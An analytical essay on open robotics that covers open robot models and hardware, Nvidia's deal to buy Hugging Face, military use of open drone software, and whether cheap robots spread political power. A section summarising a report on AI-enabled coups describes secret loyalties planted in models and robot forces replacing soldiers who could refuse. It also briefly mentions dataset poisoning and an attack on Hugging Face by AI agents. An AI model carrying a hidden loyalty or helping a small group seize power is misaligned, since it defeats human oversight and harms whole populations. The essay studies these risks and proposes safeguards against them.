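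Newer models take written instructions and can learn several tasks. In June 2025 Hugging Face released one called SmolVLA, which is small enough to run on a laptop. In its developers' tests of picking up, stacking and sorting blocks, it succeeded 78 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent without prior training on recordings that LeRobot users had shared. A much larger open model, π0 from the start-up Physical Intelligence, scored 62 per cent. The tests were small and the developers ran them on their own model, so they don't establish that SmolVLA is better than π0, but the gain from shared recordings is large enough to take more seriously.

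Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania independently tested π0 in their own laboratory without retraining it, and it completed simple tasks only roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the time.

Household jobs are harder because they consist of many steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time will finish a ten-step job only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). To finish nine times out of ten, it needs to succeed at each step about 99 per cent of the time. Closed systems have the same problem, and it is hard to tell how far ahead they are because companies such as Tesla and Figure mostly publish videos they have chosen. The four-month lag of open-weight models can't be assumed to apply to physical work.

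Retraining a model takes more powerful hardware than running it. According to Physical Intelligence's instructions for π0, running the model requires a graphics card with over 8 gigabytes of memory, retraining part of it requires over 22.5, and retraining all of it requires over 70. A gaming computer can run the model, and an expensive one can retrain part of it. To retrain all of it, an amateur would have to rent a data-centre chip by the hour, which is affordable for a short project.

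### Open bodies

The table compares some robots whose designs are public to a closed commercial one. The prices for HopeJR and Reachy Mini are those Hugging Face announced in May 2025, according to Exame's *Hugging Face avança na robótica com lançamento de dois robôs humanoides* (2025).

| Robot | Price | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | $100–130 | One desktop arm |
| Reachy Mini | $250–300 | A desktop head that talks and listens |
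| HopeJR | about $3,000 | A full-size humanoid meant to walk |
| Berkeley Humanoid Lite | under $5,000 in parts | A small walking humanoid to build at home |
| Reachy 2 | about $70,000 | Two arms on wheels, each lifting 3 kilograms |
| Unitree G1 (closed design) | about $13,500 | A child-sized walking humanoid, ready to use |

The most expensive open robot here costs five times as much as the closed one, so publishing a design does not make a machine cheap. The G1 comes from a factory that makes thousands of humanoids a year, which helps keep its price down. The Berkeley robot's low price excludes the builder's time and the cost of a 3D printer.

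Selling open humanoids has proved difficult. K-Scale Labs, a Californian start-up, took orders for one at around $9,000, then closed in November 2025 because it could not raise more money. It cancelled the orders and refunded deposits, though its designs are still public for engineers to study. An announced price is also weak evidence that a robot will reach buyers. Hugging Face expected to ship the first HopeJR and Reachy Mini robots by the end of 2025, but its 2026 robot releases reported in *NVIDIA plans to acquire Hugging Face and keep AI development platform open* (Demaitre, 2026) were for Reachy Mini and LeRobot, not HopeJR.

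Unlike an open software project, an open hardware company that publishes a good design risks having a manufacturer with a cheaper factory build it. After a student published the motor design for the Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Chinese companies were soon selling similar motors online. This gave hobbyists a useful part and the factories experience in making it.

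### What cannot be downloaded

Precise gears, for example, are hard to make at home. If the shoulder of a small arm has half a degree of play, a gripper 40 centimetres away can be off by about 3.5 millimetres (0.0087 radians × 400 millimetres). That is fine for picking up a block but not for plugging in a cable. A gear with a sixtieth of a degree of play would cut the error to about 0.1 millimetres, but it needs accurately machined steel. The Berkeley humanoid uses printed plastic gearboxes, with a gear shape that spreads the load over many teeth. This keeps the robot cheap, though plastic wears faster and bends more than steel.

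Small robot arms also depend on particular motor makers. According to *LeRobot* (2026), the library connects directly to motors from the main low-cost suppliers, Feetech, which is Chinese, and Dynamixel, a South Korean brand. Each motor contains its own gears, sensor and control chip, so an "open" arm with six motors contains six small closed machines. The magnets in the motors come mostly from China, as they do for drones. Hobbyists also have to buy lithium cells rather than make them, but this is less of a problem because many companies sell batteries.

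A robot that works away from a network needs an onboard computer. Many builders use Nvidia's Jetson boards, which have few good alternatives for running large models on battery power.

Recordings of real robots take a great deal of labour to make, but a finished dataset can be copied perfectly. The shared recordings used to train SmolVLA contain 10.6 million frames, or about 100 hours at 30 frames a second. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours, which would take one person working full time about five years to record. Simulators can supply some of the missing data, but they model soft or slippery things such as laundry and food poorly. NVIDIA names large datasets, simulation and computing among the costly resources that hold back robot development.

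As software gets cheaper, physical parts take up more of the budget. In *AI與機器人融合進入新階段*, 陳 expects open models to shorten development from months to weeks, free money for gears, motors and force sensors, and bring Chinese suppliers more business. Free software might therefore make robot builders everywhere more dependent on a few factories for these parts.

### The sale of Hugging Face

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run AI models, and more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share those models. Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in late 2025 because it did not want one dominant investor to sway its decisions, according to Observer's *Why Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue Turned Down Half a Billion Dollars*.

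Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, now says that open-source AI needs more computing, support and visibility to grow, and that he approached Nvidia for them. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. Diario TI's *Hugging Face proyecta 100 millones de desarrolladores tras el acuerdo con Nvidia* reports that Nvidia also told the American financial regulator in a filing that users will still be able to upload and download the models and datasets they choose, and that the site will support other makers' processors.

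Critics question the site's neutrality more than whether it will stay online. Olson (2026) points out that Nvidia already has an estimated 70 to 90 per cent of AI chip sales and would gain a new way to persuade developers to choose its hardware. The technology columnist Tobias Mann, as summarised in Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face*, thinks Nvidia could do this without banning rivals, by giving its own products better documentation, earlier support, more prominence or subsidised computing. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), an analyst says Nvidia would also be the first to see which models and datasets are gaining users.

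In ITPro's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers*, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester argues instead that Nvidia has strong incentives to keep Hugging Face open, because wider use of open models increases demand for computing. The portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek makes a similar point to Axios. He estimates that seven companies provide about 70 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so it wants more customers, which cheap models would help create.

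These views can be reconciled. Nvidia benefits when models are free and plentiful, especially when they run best on its chips. Hobbyists should therefore still find plenty of robot models on the site, but the one they want may work badly on a cheaper board from another maker. Nvidia already supplies onboard computers, simulators and some of the main open models for robotics. In July the two companies added Nvidia's humanoid model, GR00T 1.7, to LeRobot.

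Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such inquiries do not always lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wrote the promise of openness and had campaigned for open-weight models, resigned in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports concern that his successor may have other priorities.

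If Nvidia did neglect LeRobot, the licence would allow other people to copy the code and continue developing it. Replacing the website would be harder because someone would have to pay to store and deliver millions of large files. ROS has better protection. When an Alphabet-owned company bought the business that employed many ROS developers in 2022, the non-profit foundation kept the project.

Hugging Face has had its headquarters in the United States since 2017, as Alliancy's *L'open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?* notes. Whoever owns the company, an American restriction on open models could therefore make them unavailable to users everywhere. Nvidia's filing also mentions this risk.

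### Armies as users

Armies can use the same open robotics tools as hobbyists. Righetti and Boulanin describe ROS-M, a military version of ROS for developing autonomous systems. Most ROS code has a permissive licence, which lets anyone change it and keep the changes private. An army can therefore adopt civilian improvements without publishing its own.

Flight software has been used in war more directly. Video of Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 showed ArduPilot on screen, and its founders, who had written the first versions for hobbyists, recognised it. PX4's creator later founded Auterion, which agreed in 2025 to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Righetti and Boulanin also mention that armed groups in the Middle East have used open software with commercial drones for almost a decade.

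Some military funding has also helped civilians. DARPA paid the foundation behind ROS to improve its free simulator for the Robotics Challenge, and students still use the simulator. But an army usually gains more from the same free software than a hobbyist does, because it can afford to test the software, train people and buy parts in bulk.

### Righetti and Boulanin's proposals

The roboticist Righetti and the arms control researcher Boulanin describe several ways open robotics can create danger. The most obvious is that someone uses published work for a harmful purpose its makers never intended. Another is a cyberattack on the robots. In 2024 unknown attackers tried to hide a back door in a compression tool that came with many versions of Linux, and most ROS users admit to spending too little on security. AI creates a third danger, because someone could plant false examples in a shared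 dataset, and a general robot model takes less engineering to misuse than older, single-purpose software did. An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 by AI agents from an OpenAI experiment suggests that a shared library is a realistic target.

They judge risk by how mature the work is, who can get it and how much skill it takes to reuse. A theoretical paper on robot swarms is further from a weapon than a tested program with good instructions. Flight software poses more risk than a surgical robot because it can cause harm on a larger scale.

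They still think that closing research indiscriminately would do great damage. Open work lets newcomers enter the field, lets scientists check one another's results and speeds up the development of reliable systems. They see many possible steps between publishing everything and publishing nothing, such as leaving out a dangerous detail or releasing a version with fewer functions. Their roadmap has four parts:

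1. Teach dual-use risks and security inside ordinary robotics courses.
2. Reward risk assessment. Funders could require it, journals could count it as a contribution, and professional bodies could give awards for it.
3. Moderate the riskiest material. Preprint sites could screen papers, and code libraries could ask users of certain projects to prove who they are and state their purpose, as companies that sell synthetic genes already do.
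4. Agree on red lines, uses of robots that the field rejects, and write them into licences and terms of use.

The first two measures are cheap but would do little to reduce access, while the third, screening, could reduce it a good deal. A university researcher can easily prove who she is and why she wants the code, but a teenager building a drone at home may not be able to. Righetti and Boulanin recognise that companies or governments might use screening as an excuse to close research, and they want the whole community to set clear rules. Screening also works only on new material, because popular programs have already been copied thousands of times.

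Deciding what counts as risky would be awkward in practice. The example scoring grid multiplies likelihood by severity, each rated from 1 to 3. Work that is unlikely to cause harm but could cause severe harm scores 3. The grid marks this score as medium risk, but the caption places it in the low band, which may need no action. Much robotics research is probably of this kind.

### Pledges not to arm robots

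In 2022, six robotics companies, including Boston Dynamics, Unitree and the company that maintained ROS, signed an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to arm such robots or help others do so, and called on governments to regulate the practice. Armies have nevertheless armed Unitree's robots, apparently without the company's permission.

A company that sells a robot keeps some influence over how it is used. Boston Dynamics bars customers from arming its machines, and it can withhold repairs and updates from those who do. This works on customers who want to keep buying, but much less on an army that bought ten robots through a dealer.

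People who publish code have less control over how it is used. ArduPilot's developers have promised not to knowingly help anyone arm a vehicle that uses their software. They can refuse to answer a question or accept a contribution, but they cannot forbid the use, because ArduPilot, like Betaflight, has a licence that allows any purpose. Under the standard definition of open source, a licence may not exclude a field of activity. A developer who wants to ban weapons must therefore write a licence that does not meet this definition, and many companies and open projects would refuse to use code released under it.

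Meta's terms for its Llama models banned military use. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built a model on Llama. Meta called this unauthorised but had no way to recall the copies. Days later it lifted the ban for American defence agencies and their contractors, though it could have enforced the ban against them.

Righetti and Boulanin think such licence terms would at least give developers grounds to cut off, blacklist or sue violators. They accept that self-regulation may not be a strong enough legal basis to hold violators to account. A court might help against a company, but an army at war or an armed group is unlikely to comply with the licence.

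### Answers to the four questions

Military demand played a modest part in open robotics. DARPA paid for some of the free simulation software and much early research on legged robots. Universities, hobbyists and civilian companies did most of the other work. The war in Ukraine has made flight software better tested but has had no obvious effect on cheap desktop robot arms.

Nobody controls the published code or could easily withdraw it. Control over motors, magnets and chips is more concentrated, and control over the website where people find models may become so. Governments can also block the import of finished robots, though the American rule on mobile robots does not seem to cover an arm fixed to a desk.

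Amateurs have been able to build self-flying drones since around 2010 and trainable robot arms since 2024. They can assemble these machines but not manufacture the important parts. They can change the software more freely than the owners of almost any commercial robot, if they have the skill and, for the largest models, the money to rent a computer.

Amateurs have the robotics they do now because people chose to publish their work and because factories that serve much larger markets make cheap parts. Nobody can yet buy most of what amateurs lack. For example, no one yet knows how to make a reliable $3,000 household robot, so no army or company is withholding one.

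## Whether wider access to robots spreads power

An amateur who builds a robot arm at home gains a useful tool, but not necessarily power. Power here means the ability to make other people do something, or to resist being made to do something, so it depends on what everyone else has. If every household buys a drone and the police buy ten thousand, households may have less power than before, even though they have more technology.

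### Muskets and bombers

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. He thought the American and French revolutions had been possible because workshops almost anywhere could make a musket. He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it".

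The American historian Quigley (1983) gave a more exact version of this argument in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*. Quigley counted a weapon as cheap if an ordinary man could buy it with a year's savings or less, and as easy to use if he could learn it in weeks or months. He called weapons that were both cheap and easy to use "amateur", and those that were expensive and difficult to use "specialist". He dated the golden age of amateur weapons to about 1880, when an American could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for not much more than $100 and no government had anything better. In medieval Europe, by contrast, it took more than a hundred peasants to support one mounted fighter.

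Ancient Greece fits the rule well. By about 600 BC iron had become cheap enough, and the Greeks rich enough, that a large share of the men in most areas could afford a heavy infantryman's equipment. Citizen-soldiers then dominated Greek warfare for two centuries, and Athens became a democracy during that time.

The period since 1934 does not fit Quigley's table, which marks it as authoritarian because tanks and aircraft had replaced the rifle as the dominant weapons. Dictatorships did spread in the 1930s, but West Germany, Japan and India all became democracies in the age of jets and nuclear weapons. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies today, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*. Cheap rifles also didn't protect everyone who could buy them. Around 1880, white Southerners were using the same rifles and revolvers to keep Black Americans from voting, and they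 were better organised and had the state governments on their side.

Athens also had an expensive weapon, the warship, that probably helped its democracy. Each ship needed about 170 rowers, mostly from the poorer classes, and the city could not easily ignore men it depended on. A reader made this argument in a reply to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay about robot soldiers. The essay itself suggests something similar about modern great powers, whose weapons cost so much that only governments with wide public support can pay for enough of them. The price of a weapon may therefore matter less than how many people have to cooperate before a ruler can use it.

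### Cheaper weapons for rulers

Jacob Gerner Hariri and Asger Mose Wingender, two researchers in Copenhagen, tested the link between weapons and democracy with data on every independent state from 1820 to 2010. They traced the spread of 29 weapons that a government could use against its own people, from small arms to combat helicopters. The yearly chance of a transition to democracy was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the autocracies with the most advanced arms than in those with the least advanced, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*.

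That difference adds up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a poorly armed autocracy has a 2.5 per cent chance of becoming a democracy each year and a well-armed one has a 1.2 per cent chance. Over 30 years, their chances would be 53 per cent and 30 per cent.

Weapons have become cheaper for poor governments as well as for citizens. Wingender argues that European rulers once had to tax their people to pay for wars, and the taxpayers demanded votes in return. A ruler today can import weapons a few decades old without first building a rich economy. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness*, which uses data since 1850, also links this imbalance to more repression and more corrupt bureaucracies outside Western Europe. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a ruler who expects an uprising has good reason to buy helicopters. But these results make it hard to argue that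 falling prices favour the public by default.

Almost all of those weapons could be bought by governments but not by citizens. In 1961 Quigley hoped for new weapons so cheap and easy to use that guerrillas could make weapons of mass destruction futile, according to a passage quoted in an essay republished by the Independent Institute (1983). He thought this would allow democracy and political decentralisation to revive. Small drones seem at first to be the kind of weapon he wanted.

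### One drone or a steady supply

An attack drone costs about $500 and a pilot can learn to fly one in weeks or months, so it seems to pass both of Quigley's tests, at least in a rich country. But it makes only one flight, whereas a rifle lasts for years. A fighter who uses ten drones a month needs $60,000 worth a year, which very few people could save. Drones are more like ammunition than rifles in that somebody has to keep paying for more.

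The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, in her 2019 book *Power to the People*, distinguishes closed military technologies from open ones. Governments develop closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and restrict who can get them, while the public can buy, use and adapt open ones. Her examples of open technologies include dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 and revolutionaries were using for bombings by the 1880s. She finds that violent groups usually take up technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and useful for several purposes, and that they rarely start with the newest.

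A small drone fits this description almost perfectly, but a fleet of thousands acting together does not, because it needs factories, a communications network that survives jamming, and recordings to train its software. In *Technological Change and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Hammes (2018) expected cheap drones to spread military power to smaller states and groups, but he warned that those with thousands of drones may still lack the logistics and people to use them. He proposed making the drones autonomous, because no army could supply enough pilots.

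Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* offers a second way to predict who benefits. He argues that adopting a military innovation takes money and organisational change, and that a country or group can fail for lack of either. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group that adopts it has to recruit and plan differently, and he found that older groups with settled habits often did not make those changes.

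According to his theory, a young militia may learn to use drones faster than a large army, though the army will overtake the militia once it has reorganised. Dictatorships can reorganise their forces too. *A Democratic Advantage?* gives the example of the German armed forces between 1864 and 1942, and credits their promotion on merit and openness to change.

The table applies both theories to drones.

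| | Money | Organisation | Who can manage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | Hundreds of dollars | One pilot | Many individuals |
| A regular supply for a small unit | Thousands of dollars a month | Pilots, a workshop and reliable suppliers | Armed groups and networks of volunteers |
| A coordinated fleet | Factories, or a foreign government's help | Trained units, shared data, repairs and secure communications | Mostly states |

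Ukrainian volunteers supplied small units early in the war, but the state now provides most of the drones. Individuals can do a lot with a single machine and published software. But they need an organisation to fight an army for more than a few days, and the people who run that organisation gain much of the power.

### Who has gained so far

The number of armed groups using drones has risen quickly. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state groups, including gangs and local militias, that had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. An earlier count in *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, was just over 65 groups known to possess drones. The difference probably reflects how each organisation defines a group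 as well as real growth.

Colombia shows how fast the change can be. ACLED recorded one drone attack there in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry's figures differ but also rose each year, from none to 61 to 333.

African figures are harder to compare. ADF Magazine, a US military publication, reports nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents in Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) documented 245 strikes in their study of four groups in the Sahel and around Lake Chad, where drone use had been rudimentary in 2023. The two totals cover different periods and places, so they don't necessarily conflict. The Institute for Security Studies, based in South Africa, counted only about nine armed groups on the continent with military-grade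 drones in 2025. Worldwide, over 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*.

Myanmar may be the strongest evidence that open technology gives weaker groups power. Many armed groups have been fighting the military government there since the 2021 coup. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, attribute the rapid spread of drones among these groups to commercial parts, published knowledge, informal networks for sharing it and improvised production. The army has since built up its own drone force, as Horowitz's theory would predict.

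Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, and they have made both sides in the war more dependent on foreign governments. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) reports ACLED's finding that the army gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt. The rival Rapid Support Forces get theirs through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming them.

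Wider access to robots has not pushed states out of war. ACLED found government forces involved in 74 per cent of the world's violent events in 2025, the highest share since it began worldwide coverage six years earlier. This is only a rough guide to state power, because the war in Ukraine accounts for many of the events and the figure counts government involvement regardless of who won.

When a militia acquires drones, power spreads from the government to the militia's commanders, but the people in the villages it controls may have less power than before. Non-state groups and mobs were responsible for about two-thirds of the violence against civilians in 2025.

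### Soldiers who cannot refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and sent troops into the city. Special forces officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power by force needs many people to help, and those people can refuse or warn others.
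2. AI could do the planning and robots could do the fighting, so the plotters would need far fewer people.
3. A small group that controls enough of these systems could therefore take over a country whose soldiers and officials would never have agreed to it.

In an invented example, each officer has a 90 per cent chance of going along with a plot. If the plot needs 20 officers, all of them will go along only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent if it needs three. Real officers watch one another before deciding, so their choices are not independent, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer chances to fail.

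Hadshar describes three ways to gain control of military AI. A government might build systems that obey the head of state instead of the law. A developer might give a model a secret loyalty, which it could pass on to the models it helps to build. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else might break into many systems at once. The force they gained control of wouldn't have to be large, because a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country after persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

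Robot forces could also help a ruler already in office. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* points out that rulers have often recruited police from a different ethnic group so that the police would feel less sympathy for the people they controlled. Autonomous weapons would serve the same purpose on a much larger scale, and would be hard to bribe.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several safeguards. Developers and governments would agree that AI systems must not help anyone stage a coup, and that military systems must obey the law even when a senior official orders otherwise. Independent auditors would check AI systems for secret loyalties, and better computer security would make it harder to insert them. Several institutions would have access to the most powerful models, so that a legislature or court could check what the executive was doing with them. Armed forces would avoid relying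 on a single supplier.

A robot that obeys the law has to decide what the law is. After a disputed election, two people may both claim to be president, each with judges and lawyers in support. Human officers face the same problem, but there are thousands of them and they don't all reach the same answer, while a whole fleet of robots running the same software probably would.

Armed forces may also resist the safeguard. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic's models partly because it feared they would refuse an instruction in the middle of an operation, and a model that refuses to join a coup needs that ability. A narrow list of forbidden actions might satisfy both sides, though coup plotters would try to describe their plan as something the list doesn't forbid.

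Others may doubt the danger, and Hadshar accepts that mature democracies almost never have coups and that armies will hopefully be careful with weapons an enemy might hack. But she argues that rivalry between great powers could rush armies into using them. The scenario is also distant with today's machines, because a humanoid with a two-hour battery can't hold a capital city without many human helpers.

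If millions of families own robots that take updates from one company, whoever controls that company could conceivably use an update to give the robots new orders. Despite its wide access to robots, such a country would be easier to take over than a country with none. Owners would be safer if they could refuse updates or install their own software.

### The people that drones still need

Drone warfare has so far required a lot of people. A reader who replied to the essay about robot soldiers argues that flying drones at the front demands skill, stamina and initiative, so a country at war has to inspire large numbers of capable young people. The reader thinks the political future depends on whether the dominant military unit is a middle-class engineer with a cheap drone or an AI executive with a model worth billions.

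Ukraine looks much more like the first of these. Its drone war depends on pilots, mechanics and the staff of small companies, many of whom could have left the country or done something else.

Another reply is that robots can destroy an army, but after the fighting a government also needs people to work, pay taxes and not sabotage the railways. One reader claims that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel everyone nearby. Others answer that some rulers would do this, and that many wars aim only to destroy an enemy's forces, which requires no occupation.

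A ruler depends on people both to fight and to produce, and automation could end one dependence before the other. A ruler with robot soldiers but human workers could survive a mutiny but still fear a general strike. Hadshar is more concerned about the point at which machines do both. Healthy, contented people are productive and pay more taxes, which gives governments a selfish reason to look after them. If a few AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, that reason would largely disappear. Elections might continue, but officials would have less to lose by ignoring them.

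This seems a long way off, given how badly robots still do household jobs. But as long as drones need many willing people, those people have some political influence, and each improvement in autonomy reduces it.

### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain network, set out a case for wide access in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He thinks people should prioritise speeding up technologies that help defence more than attack and don't put anyone in charge. His examples include vaccines, better air filtering, encryption and fact-checking tools. If people can protect themselves, they don't need a powerful ruler to do it, and an aggressor gains less by attacking. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped its local self-government last.

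For robots, this would mean favouring interceptors over attack drones, and machines that run their own software over ones a company controls remotely. Hammes gives some reason to think cheap drones already favour defence. An advancing army has to move in the open, while a defender can hide the launchers, so he thinks swarms may make defence the stronger form of war. Quigley associated strong defence with smaller political units.

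The best reply is that the same technology can serve both defence and attack. The drones that stop an advancing column can also strike an airfield far behind the front. Even a purely defensive machine can help an aggressor, because a state with excellent interceptors has less to fear from retaliation. Defence also often needs shared spending. A household can buy its own air filter but not a network of interceptors for a city, and the people who run that network will have some power over everyone under it.

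Buterin accepts that decentralised defence might not be enough against very advanced AI. In a January 2025 follow-up, he considered giving international bodies the ability to sharply cut the world's industrial computing power for a year or two in an emergency. This measure would be very centralised, though he meant it to be temporary.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more pessimistic. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", his term for a world with limited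 ability to prevent crimes, limited global government and people with widely differing motives.

His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Physics happened to make the real bomb very difficult to build, but nobody knew this in advance.

Access matters so much in his argument because the risk grows with the number of people who have it. Suppose each person who could use a devastating weapon has a one in a million chance of doing so in any year. The yearly chance that at least one of them does is about 0.1 per cent with 1,000 such people, 63 per cent with a million (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰), and nearly 100 per cent with ten million. No realistic amount of education or policing would make everyone harmless.

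This argument does not apply to today's robots. Someone with a homemade drone can commit murder but cannot devastate a civilisation, and neither can ten thousand such people acting separately. The argument would begin to apply if one person could direct an enormous autonomous fleet, or have robots build one. For now a fleet requires an organisation, which is a protection as well as an obstacle, because a plan that needs hundreds of helpers usually loses some of them.

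As remedies, Bostrom discusses much more intensive surveillance, to stop people before they act, and stronger global government. The most serious objection is that whoever ran such a system could use it to stay in power forever, and anyone planning a coup would try to capture it first. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and does not claim that the surveillance would be worth it overall. Orwell weighed the same two dangers in 1945, when he wrote that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock might have brought back barbarism, or might have ended national sovereignty and the police state.

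Buterin and Bostrom disagree less about small robots than about technology in general. Restricting motors or flight software affects students and farmers but does little about the danger, which comes mostly from explosives and from large numbers of machines acting together. Governments already control explosives, and they could require licences for very large autonomous fleets without restricting what hobbyists build at home. But licensing would not stop a government from using its own fleet against its citizens. Preventing that would require limits on the armed forces themselves, which countries that fear falling behind a rival will be reluctant to accept.
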